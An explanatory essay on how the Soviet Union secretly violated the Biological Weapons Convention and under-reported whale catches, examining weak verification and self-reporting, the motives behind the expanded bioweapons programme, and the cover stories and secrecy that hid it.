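# Secret cheating on restraint agreements: Soviet biological weapons, falsified whale catches and the deferral of AI decisions

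## What did the two treaties forbid, and how was compliance checked?

During the Cold War the Soviet Union secretly broke two international agreements. One was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government signed it in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, but kept enlarging its weapons programme. At its height the programme employed about 65,000 people, according to the *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The other agreement was the 1946 whaling convention, under which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets the rules for hunting whales. In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), Ivashchenko and Clapham used formerly secret Soviet industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists from the fleets to estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales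 and left 178,726 of them out of its reports to the IWC.

### Cheating, quitting and objecting

Secret defection means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. It differs from leaving, which both treaties allowed. A party to the BWC can withdraw on three months' notice if it tells the other parties and the United Nations Security Council which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. A member of the whaling convention could leave on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January. It could also stay and formally object to a new rule, which then did not bind it.

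Norway and the Netherlands used their right to leave the whaling convention for a few seasons around 1960, during a dispute over how to divide the catch. The remaining members could then no longer agree on a catch limit, but everyone knew the two had left and could adjust. When a state cheats secretly, its rivals get no such warning, so they keep making sacrifices in return for restraint that does not exist.

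Verification, meaning any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, should protect the parties to a treaty. Visits by foreign inspectors are the familiar form, but satellite photographs can also work if the forbidden thing is large and outdoors.

### What the BWC bans, and what it leaves alone

In Article I of the BWC, states promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes, other biological agents or toxins of types or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Other articles require each state to destroy what it already has or turn it to peaceful use, not to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and to enforce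 the ban on its own territory.

The treaty does not list forbidden germs or set numerical limits on their quantities. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), a professor of international law, calls its test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion in an introductory note for the United Nations. He interprets the permitted purposes as covering vaccines and antidotes, methods of treatment, protective clothing and filtration systems, and observes that the treaty does not ban research into defence against biological weapons. Researchers working on such defences have good reason to want this latitude, because they cannot test an anthrax vaccine without anthrax.

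The ban is hard to police because much of the equipment is dual use, meaning it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and an outsider who saw it running would still have to work out what the product was for. Under the treaty, each government judges for itself what its peaceful purposes require, and nobody is assigned to check that judgment.

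### How the text lost some of its strength

Diplomats handled chemical and biological weapons together until the late 1960s. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because agreement on those looked easier. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reproduces the full draft that Britain submitted in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The draft already contained the purpose test, a ban on research "aimed at production" of forbidden agents, and a procedure for investigating complaints.

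The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 30 March 1971. US and Soviet diplomats worked out a text between themselves from April to August, and the two sides introduced identical drafts on 5 August. Nicholas Sims, writing for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, judges that these talks "gutted" the British draft of many of its strong points. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says the key deletions were the ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification.

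The research ban had disappeared by the August draft, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The draft forbids states to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" agents but does not mention research. It also lacks the word "protective", which was added to Article I before the treaty opened for signature and explicitly included defensive programmes among the permitted purposes. A laboratory could then study how to make a germ more dangerous and cite the text to justify the work as protective.

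The second deletion needs more care, because "on-site verification" suggests inspectors on regular rounds, and the 1969 draft had none. It provided for investigation after a complaint, by two different routes:

- A state that believed an enemy had used biological weapons against it could go straight to the UN Secretary-General. A Security Council resolution, meant to pass alongside the treaty, would have authorised the Secretary-General in advance to investigate "without delay".
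- A state that suspected any other breach, such as secret production, had to complain to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked.

The second route covered a hidden factory whose product nobody had used. So even the 1969 British text would probably have done little to expose the programme the Soviet Union later built. It did offer a fast and fairly independent inquiry into the use of biological weapons, and a clearer ban on offensive research.

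British ministers knew what they had given up. In November 1971 Greville Janner, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would try to restore the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's inquiry. The minister, Joseph Godber, replied that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk, according to Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament. Sims suspects that Western governments were so grateful for the Soviet change of mind in March that they stopped pressing points Moscow might resist. Judging by later events, Godber seems to have had the better case on inspection. The Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification until the Stockholm Conference of 1986, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, so harder bargaining in 1971 would most likely have produced no treaty. The argument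 is weaker for the research ban, which did not require states to admit foreign inspectors.

The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. States could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

### What a suspicious state could do

If a government believed in 1980 that another party was making weapons, it was to consult under Article V, in which the parties promise to "co-operate in solving any problems" directly or through suitable UN procedures. If consultation failed, the government could complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and its complaint was to include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Council could then open an investigation, with which every party had promised to cooperate.

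The Soviet Union could block a Security Council inquiry into itself or an ally, because any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a decision of substance. Some suggested during the negotiations that the permanent members give up the veto for investigations under the treaty, but the suggestion failed. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. On paper, that rule would cover many complaints under the treaty, but the Council has rarely applied it since its early years.

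Even without a veto, a complaining state would also have had to submit evidence before an investigation, which was the obvious way to get that evidence. A government with only an odd satellite photograph and a rumour had little to submit.

No state lodged an Article VI complaint while the Soviet Union existed. The first came in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The proposal to investigate got two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Several members said that Russia had offered no credible evidence. This is the only complaint made under Article VI, and it is a poor test of the procedure because it persuaded so few members.

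Other arms treaties of the same period had better ways to check compliance. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors. The US-Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites and radar, which could collect data without anyone entering the other country. These methods are suited to observing missile silos and submarines, but not a fermenter inside a building.

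### The rules for whaling

The whaling convention was older and much more detailed. Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union, signed it in Washington in December 1946, and it took effect in November 1948. It aimed to conserve whale stocks and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". Each member government has one seat and one vote on the IWC. The working rules are in an annex, the Schedule, which the Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority.

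The Schedule to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) banned the killing of gray and right whales, except to feed aboriginal communities. It also protected calves and the females accompanying them. It closed large areas of sea to factory ships, which cut up and boil down the catch, and limited their Antarctic season for baleen whales (filter feeders such as blue and fin whales) to mid-December through 1 April. It set minimum lengths of 70 feet for blue whales, 55 for fin whales, 40 for sei whales, and 35 for humpback and sperm whales.

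The Schedule also limited the Antarctic catch of baleen whales to 16,000 blue whale units a season for all nations together. Whaling nations had introduced the unit in 1931 to hold down the output of whale oil, and it weights species by the oil they yield. One blue whale equals 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or 6 sei whales.

For example, in one Antarctic season at the start of the 1960s, the Soviet factory fleet *Sovetskaya Rossiya* killed 131 blue whales, 796 fin whales, 2,176 humpbacks and 646 sei whales, according to internal figures given by Ivashchenko and Clapham. That converts to 131 + 398 + 870.4 + 107.7, or about 1,507 units. The fleet also took 1,274 sperm whales, which did not count because the unit excluded toothed whales, and 23 right whales, which had no unit value because killing them was illegal.

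The unit was a crude conservation tool because whalers could fill the quota with whatever species was nearest, including the one closest to collapse. The Commission did not replace it with separate limits for each species in the Antarctic until 1972. The unit also had a weakness as a means of control, because the end of the season depended on reported catches. The convention forbade the Commission to divide the 16,000 units among fleets, so all fleets drew on a common pool. Every week governments reported their fleets' running totals to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics at Sandefjord in Norway. The Commission, or a body it chose, used those totals to calculate when the pool would run out, and whaling had to stop on that date. Unreported whales were left out of the calculation and so did not bring the date closer.

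### Who counted the whales

The written reporting requirements were thorough. For each whale, governments had to supply the date and approximate position of the kill, the species, sex and length, and the length of any foetus. The Schedule prescribes the steel tape measure and the spiked handle that holds it to the deck. Governments also had to report how much oil and meal each ship produced.

The inspectors who checked these entries worked for the government that submitted them. Every factory ship carried at least two, enough to keep watch day and night, and the state whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid them. If they recorded an infraction, that state prosecuted the offender and informed the Commission of the penalty. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the system had no way for one country to report another's violations. Foreign observers came aboard only from 1972, under the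 International Observer Scheme.

This arrangement provided some check on a Norwegian or British company, at least in principle, because the inspector answered to a government and the captain to a private owner. The Soviet state, by contrast, owned the fleet, set its production targets, paid its inspectors and sent the catch figures to Sandefjord.

The Soviet Union could escape some rules it disliked without cheating, because the whaling convention let governments opt out of amendments. When the Commission amended the Schedule, each government had 90 days to object. If one did, the amendment was delayed for everybody by another 90 days so that others could object too, and it then bound only those that had not objected. The International Whaling Commission (1951) told its members in a circular letter that an Australian objection to a new rule on sperm whales had arrived on 13 November, four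 days before the deadline. The Soviet Union objected many times, including to lower catch limits and to the protection of blue whales.

But an objection had drawbacks for a state that wanted to catch more than its rivals. It was public, and the extra 90 days gave competitors time to object too. Objections also applied only to amendments. The ban on killing right whales was in the original Schedule, so a government that wanted to hunt them had to leave the convention, stretch the exemption for scientific research, or hide the catch.

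### Each state as its own witness

Both treaties relied mainly on what each state reported about itself. The whaling convention required catch figures, and false figures can contradict one another or the condition of the whale stocks. The BWC initially required no data. Not until 1986 did a review conference agree that parties should exchange data on matters such as their research centres and laboratories, and each government still supplied its own. Ward (2004), in *The Nonproliferation Review*, writes that verification under the BWC, to the extent it was achievable at all, implicitly relied on the parties to police themselves. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five security agreements for lessons about AI treaties and find that the BWC has no formal inspection process and relies too much on self-reporting.

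The United States handled its own compliance the same way. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they were obeying the convention.

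## Why did the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons programme as it signed the ban?

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, so obeying the new treaty would have meant closing a programme four decades old. Instead, the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a "massive expansion", which Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971, about when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty. The expanded programme was to use genetic engineering, the cutting and joining of genes from different organisms, which American laboratories were then inventing. Soviet scientists hoped to make germs that could withstand antibiotics and vaccines.

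### A decision without documents

The evidence for how this happened is thin. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all Soviet documents on the programme from that time remain classified, and that the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or had an offensive purpose. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the secret work. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how their leaders had reached the decision. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of these scientists for a long history of the programme that they wrote together, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

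Few people knew enough about the programme to discuss it. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners about military strategy and compiled the results in two volumes. Zilinskas reports that neither volume contains the word "biological".

The date of the decision to expand the programme is uncertain. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, writes that scientists asked for the programme in 1972 and Brezhnev launched it by secret decree in 1973. The dates may be compatible. Zilinskas cites a top-secret edict of 1971 and further orders of 1973 that created a new military directorate to run the work, so the leaders could have approved the expansion first and taken two years to organise it. Alibek was still a student then and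 must have learned the story second-hand. Leitenberg told an audience in 2012 that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not, according to notes by the historian Wellerstein, *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

### The scientist and the general

Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, told Zilinskas that by the late 1960s the old programme had become so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also in a poor state. Stalin and then Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and for a generation biologists who disagreed with him risked public humiliation or a prison camp. Lysenko lost official backing after 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular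 biology.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted protein chemist and keen party member, wanted to fix this. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply modern biotechnology to biological weapons. He is said to have modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin to build nuclear weapons, and to have asked for a commitment on a similar scale.

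This account reached the West through Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989. He had never read the memorandum and was repeating what friends in the Academy had told him. Leitenberg's lecture slides (University of Maryland, 2013) name three other senior scientists behind the memorandum and call their motive "parochial" because they were competing for money to do molecular genetics.

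Several former weapons scientists said in interviews that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain power and fund scientists he favoured. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would ignore an offer of ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine. Later events are better evidence of his motives. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which is what a man trying to rescue Soviet biology would have wanted. In 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Brezhnev had personally backed the modernisation of the field, and mentioned its value for medicine and farming, though he could hardly have mentioned weapons to an American.

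Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the military. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor and former health minister, had directed the programme since the 1950s and believed in it passionately. His critics in the defence ministry complained that it was not "solving problems". Zilinskas thinks the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons may have helped those critics, since the US government had apparently concluded that the weapons were of little military use.

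Genetic engineering let Smirnov reply by promising weapons that Western medicine could not treat and warning that the Americans would build them first. He could have supported the warning with "Ethnic Weapons", the lead article in the November 1970 issue of a US Army staff college journal, which discussed agents that might harm only certain peoples. A Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such an article without official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of American journals. Zilinskas writes that Smirnov "undoubtedly" received the article, but cites no record of it. He says Smirnov also received an article on American "genetic weapons" by two retired Soviet generals, but it appeared in 1977, too late to have influenced the decision.

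### Leaders who left weapons to the soldiers

Brezhnev's Politburo rarely questioned what the armed forces asked for. Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer of the General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, recalled that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left it to the defence minister to say what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at the Academy of Sciences, remembered "essentially no political oversight" of such decisions. Zilinskas infers that the Politburo handed the question of biological weapons to the General Staff as well.

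That inference has weaknesses. Both men were talking mainly about nuclear and conventional forces. Alibek says Brezhnev took some interest, was in awe of academicians and sat through private lectures on genetics from Ovchinnikov. According to the University of Maryland slides, the defence ministry was "not enthused" about the decision and partly carried on with its older methods, so it seems unlikely to have driven the expansion. Perhaps Brezhnev approved of the science and left its military use to others. Soviet officials used the phrase "there is an opinion" for a preference known to come from the top, and they carried out such preferences without asking questions. A project could then go ahead without any leader seriously considering whether it was worth breaking a treaty for.

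The generals were also used to copying American weapons. Around 1970 they judged that the United States led in missile quality, in fitting several warheads to one missile and in strategic naval forces. Former planners described Soviet weapons development as largely "reactive and imitative". Leitenberg finds the same habit in biology, where almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. This motive did not require anyone to believe that the United States was cheating. American scientists were far ahead in molecular biology, and a general could worry about that lead even if all their work was civilian.

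Zilinskas also raises a more political possibility. Brezhnev was pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with the West, against opposition at home. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while," and said that massive military programmes would continue so that the Soviet Union could return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. A new biological programme would have fitted that promise. But the quotation comes from an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, not a transcript, and such a secret programme could have reassured only the few opponents of détente who knew about it.

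### Why Moscow doubted the American renunciation

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. That September, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a memorandum in favour of renunciation. Meselson later told PBS's *Plague War* that the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons, and that developing germ weapons would give others the same power: "Why pioneer it for other people?" This argument rested on American self-interest, so a suspicious rival had some reason to take the announcement seriously.

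Alibek says that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of the American claim to have ended its programme. They noticed that the Army had opened a medical research unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the programme, and that former weapons scientists had gone to work there. The unit's stated purpose was defence, but they knew from Biopreparat that a stated purpose could be a cover. Other Soviet officials held that the work had moved to universities and private companies. This suspicion had a little basis. The US Army told Congress in 1977 that its old programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms, so an outsider could reasonably wonder whether all of that work had stopped.

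The United States tried to show that it had given up its biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972 and let American and foreign reporters watch. In August 1972 it received four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, at a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. By then the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and had probably approved the expansion of its own programme, so his disappointment is unlikely to have caused that decision. At most, the Americans missed a chance to persuade someone in Moscow to reconsider it.

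Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the security service. The speakers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same, but they never offered any evidence. Some listeners found this a crude appeal to patriotism, while others, including Alibek, believed it for years.

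Alibek changed his mind about whether the United States had a biological weapons programme in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas he found dust on the floor of one building and a notebook dated 1973. Another member of the group, an officer, had the bus stopped so that he could climb a water tower and check that it really was a water tower. Before the trip, Alibek's superior had told him to come back with evidence of an American programme, according to an essay on his memoir in The New York Review of Books. When Alibek returned without any, the superior helped write a summary for the Kremlin claiming that the trip had proved the programme existed.

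Alibek came to think that the most senior officials must have known since 1969 that the Americans had stopped, because the capable Soviet intelligence services had found no evidence of a continuing programme. He was guessing about people far above him. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, described the Soviet programme to Mikhail Gorbachev in a private memorandum and said that the United States was doing the same. According to Leitenberg's slides, Zaikov was one of only four men who knew everything about the programme. The claim was therefore made even at the very top, where it was not needed to motivate laboratory staff. However, Leitenberg also found disinformation in the memorandum, and Zaikov may have been misleading Gorbachev.

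### The double agent's messages

American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence to mislead Soviet scientists about which agents the United States was studying. They did this partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was working for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement they added the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme.

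The rest of the US government did not know about the deception. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in the first half of 1971, while American diplomats were preparing to negotiate the treaty text with Moscow. The messages stopped by the middle of the year. Nobody has established whether the Americans tried to correct the false intelligence. Wellerstein doubts that they could have, because a statement that the earlier intelligence was invented would itself have looked like a trick.

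In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, asked whether the American operation had backfired. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish", but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The American messages are not mentioned in the Central Committee papers he obtained from 1986 to 1992, or in any surviving account of the scientists' memorandum. He also asked former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists about the messages, and none had heard of them.

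This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the papers begin about fifteen years after the decision and hardly any of the people he could interview would have had access to secret intelligence on the subject in 1970. Intelligence services also normally hide their sources from those who read their reports, so officials could have picked up the story without hearing of a double agent. According to Zilinskas, the service that received the messages routinely gave the General Staff exaggerated figures on American strength, which the generals used to obtain money from the Politburo. The timing also fits, because the false story arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Smirnov needed an American threat.

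Leitenberg and Zilinskas had been more open to the idea in their book. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. This claim is narrower than saying the deception caused the breach of the treaty, so Leitenberg did not quite contradict himself two years later. When Zilinskas explained the decision in 2016, he gave six factors and did not include the messages.

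They probably strengthened an existing suspicion. Garthoff found an archive reference to a decree of August 1967, in which the Soviet leadership reviewed evidence of a successful American chemical and biological programme and ordered matching preparations. The American programme was real at that point. The KGB went on telling scientists the same story for two decades without any proof, which suggests that it didn't need American prompting.

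### Cheats, bureaucrats or believers

The harshest explanation is that Moscow meant to cheat from the start. The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the Soviet authorities saw the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly, and that Ovchinnikov persuaded Brezhnev to use it as cover. Leitenberg's slides list "pure cynical deception" among the possible motives. The secrecy rules give this explanation some support. Zilinskas says the programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, so somebody was planning for a breach.

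Even if the Soviet leaders planned to break the treaty, there is only weak evidence that they signed it for that purpose. Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969 and asked for nothing in return. If the Soviet leaders believed him, they could have had a monopoly on biological weapons without a treaty, and signing one could at most have bound later presidents and other countries. If they did not believe him, they could not have expected a monopoly. Alibek's chapter on Ovchinnikov's campaign does not mention the treaty. According to Alibek, the argument that persuaded the generals was that it was dangerous to be behind the West in anything.

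A runaway bureaucracy explains other facts better, especially that nobody has found out what the weapons were for. Former scientists guessed at uses such as spreading plague among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or attacking China. After more than a decade of research, Leitenberg still could not say whom the military planned to use them against or when. He suggests in his slides that if the means of delivery were as poor as they seem, this was a procurement programme "run amok". Wellerstein liked this explanation but did not think it quite logical. The explanation accounts for the programme's size and long life more easily than for its approval, since the Central Committee agreed to it and part of the military was lukewarm.

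Many of the scientists and some of the officers were probably motivated by a sincere belief that the Americans were cheating. The leaders are less likely to have believed it, because they had long made such accusations knowing them to be false. Central Committee papers from 1953 state that the Soviet charges of American germ warfare in Korea were fraudulent. Proof of American good faith probably would not have changed the outcome either. Ovchinnikov would still have wanted his laboratories and Smirnov his directorate, and planners would have found a weapon more attractive if the enemy had given it up and might neglect to defend against it.

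The most likely explanation is therefore that a scientist and a general each had their own reasons to want the programme, and that the American threat, partly believed and partly invented, helped them persuade leaders who seldom refused a weapon to approve it. The treaty those leaders were about to sign also gave them little reason to fear exposure. They knew they had approved the programme, whatever they thought the Americans were doing, yet when the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it did not possess any biological weapons.

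## How was the programme hidden, and what did it produce?

To keep that declaration believable, the Soviet Union had to hide the purpose of dozens of laboratories and factories from foreign governments and from most of the people who worked in them. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of the expanded programme, as did Biopreparat. In testimony to the US Congress in 2014, Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large military test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

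### The network after 1972

The defence ministry's part was the oldest. Its 15th Directorate ran institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and also supervised Biopreparat. The agriculture ministry had five institutes working on diseases of livestock and crops. One of them, in Kazakhstan, had a military guard unit and usually a director of high military rank, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999). The health ministry's anti-plague institutes mostly investigated outbreaks among civilians, but they also developed vaccines against germs that the military had modified.

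The new part of the programme was Biopreparat, which on paper belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. But the defence ministry paid for it, and a lieutenant general headed it. A secret council under the virologist Vladimir Zhdanov chose its research programmes. Brezhnev and his prime minister approved the council's members, so Brezhnev was somewhat closer to the work than some of his officers remembered. Biopreparat's leading institutes included one for bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow; one for viruses in Siberia, known as Vector; and one in Leningrad under Pasechnik, who later defected.

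The number of sites is uncertain. Bozheyeva and colleagues count about 40 in Biopreparat alone, which is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's total for all four parts of the programme. The counts probably differ because many Biopreparat factories did ordinary civilian work, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to include a medicine factory that also had a wartime task.

The test site was on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, which was surrounded by desert and guarded by patrol boats. Officers and their families lived at the northern end, with a school and a nursery, and the army tested weapons at the southern end, downwind. It also tested protective clothing there, including gear for Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Russian officers later told visitors from Kazakhstan that the island had been used only for defensive tests. This was a lie, but they could point to real defensive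 work. By 1990 the site was becoming less isolated because irrigation projects had drained so much of the sea that the island had grown to ten times its original size.

### How many people worked on it

Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, also gives the figure of 65,000 employees. Theriot, who reviewed the book for a US Air Force journal, writes that the figure covers scientists, engineers and support staff. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives 60,000. The auditors got that figure from a former deputy chief of Biopreparat living in Virginia, evidently Alibek.

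Far fewer people knew how to make a weapon. An official of the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, told GAO that there might be 5,000 senior scientists and another 10,000 staff with relevant skills. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* reports that Alibek thought roughly 100 people could create a biological weapon from beginning to end, while the centre's first director thought about 25,000 might pose a real risk of spreading dangerous knowledge. These estimates are of different groups, and the centre had some reason to give high figures because it was raising money to employ these people. If Alibek was even roughly right, fewer than one employee in 500 understood the whole process.

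### A cover with real products

The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Zilinskas writes that this industry gave Biopreparat its "legend", the Soviet term for a cover story. The country was already building microbiology institutes, so a new one needed little explanation.

The cover worked better because part of it was true. About 15 per cent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, according to the University of Maryland slides, and this gave managers something to tell local people. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which specialised in anthrax, also developed vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines. A visitor or neighbour could have seen real products and met people who believed the plant existed to make them.

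The 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat was secret, but a public edict on civilian biotechnology in 1974 also helped to hide the programme. The 1974 edict was a genuine policy that benefited civilian scientists. It also gave foreign analysts, and Soviet scientists outside the programme, an innocent explanation for the new buildings and the recruitment of young biologists. Without it, so much spending on a backward science might have looked odd.

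### What the staff were told

Biopreparat used two cover stories inside its own institutes. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work. Employees who saw too much to believe this were told the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against biological weapons. Only people with an "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

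The closed legend was the cleverer of the two. It explained why a laboratory kept dangerous germs and why nobody could talk about them. It also described work that the treaty allowed, so an employee who believed it had no violation to report. The government told much the same story abroad, declaring only a defensive programme in the data exchanges that began after the 1986 review conference.

It is hard to know how many of the staff believed any of this. Domaradskij, who helped to found Biopreparat, said only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for. But according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik realised the true purpose of his laboratory, which was nominally developing vaccines and ways to protect crops, only after it was up and running. Former weapons scientists have a reason to say they were deceived. Still, a specialist who worked on one step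 of a process could have been genuinely unsure about the rest, and had good reason not to ask.

Scientists at the defence ministry's institutes learned that the treaty existed, but Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about it. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks. A Soviet biologist could therefore have heard of the treaty without being able to check whether their own work violated it.

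### Secrets inside the government

According to Zilinskas, very few civilian officials or military officers held F clearance, which ranked above the clearance for nuclear work, when Soviet leaders were deciding to expand the programme. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know the war plans, so a director could spend a career developing a weapon without learning whether the army had a plan to use it, or against whom.

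The rest of the secrecy system kept people from working out the whole programme from the parts they knew. Institutes went by post office box numbers, such as 2076 for Stepnogorsk. Each institute had two KGB departments, which kept the records and controlled all communications. Papers for the party leadership used the term "Special Problems" for biological weapons.

These rules also kept information from the diplomats who had to defend the Soviet record. In January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 officials a draft that proposed exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States. Documents published in English in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having such weapons. The deputy foreign minister,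 Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording the next day and called it "unfortunate". Two party officials complained that he had "no right to disclose" such information, even to the 15 officials.

The University of Maryland slides list Zaikov, Yazov, the KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov and Gorbachev as the men who knew everything. Gorbachev may not have, since Zaikov's memorandum to him was so selective that Hoffman concludes Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. Secrecy therefore protected the programme both from foreign governments and from anyone at home who might have questioned its value.

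### Factories waiting for a war

The Soviet Union stored some biological weapons but relied heavily on factories that could make more. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these standby plants and estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for a major war with the United States. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six that belonged to Biopreparat, and the agriculture ministry had others.

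Stepnogorsk is the best documented of the secret plants. Construction began in 1982 on land behind a civilian biotechnology plant called Progress, which supplied electricity, heat and some of the specialists. The secret plant had 350 employees in 1984 and about 800 by 1991, but the war it was built for never came, and it never ran at full capacity. In 1989 the authorities decided to convert some of its production lines to civilian products such as insulin, and specialists from a Moscow institute drew up the technical documents. The conversion never took place because funding stopped when the Soviet Union broke up, but nobody seems to have thought it technically unworkable.

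From outside, a standby plant looks much like an underused drug factory. It uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and a government can say it is keeping the spare capacity for an epidemic. In peacetime there may be no forbidden product on the site, and the best evidence of the plant's purpose is the mobilisation order, which is kept elsewhere. The treaty's ban on equipment is also hard to apply, because Article I covers equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and a fermenter only makes them.

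In an assessment the CIA released in 2015, its analysts wrote that the Soviet programme could limit its research, development and testing to what might pass as defensive, yet have enough agent for weapons within months of starting production. A country with such a programme might look compliant on almost any day an inspector visited.

The disguise was less convincing from inside. Stepnogorsk had buildings designed for turning agents into weapons and a steel chamber for testing munitions, neither of which an insulin manufacturer would need. An inspector with access to every building would have had reason to ask awkward questions, though perhaps not proof. In 1999 GAO auditors saw ten advanced test chambers at another former weapons institute in Russia, where scientists were using them for toxicology research.

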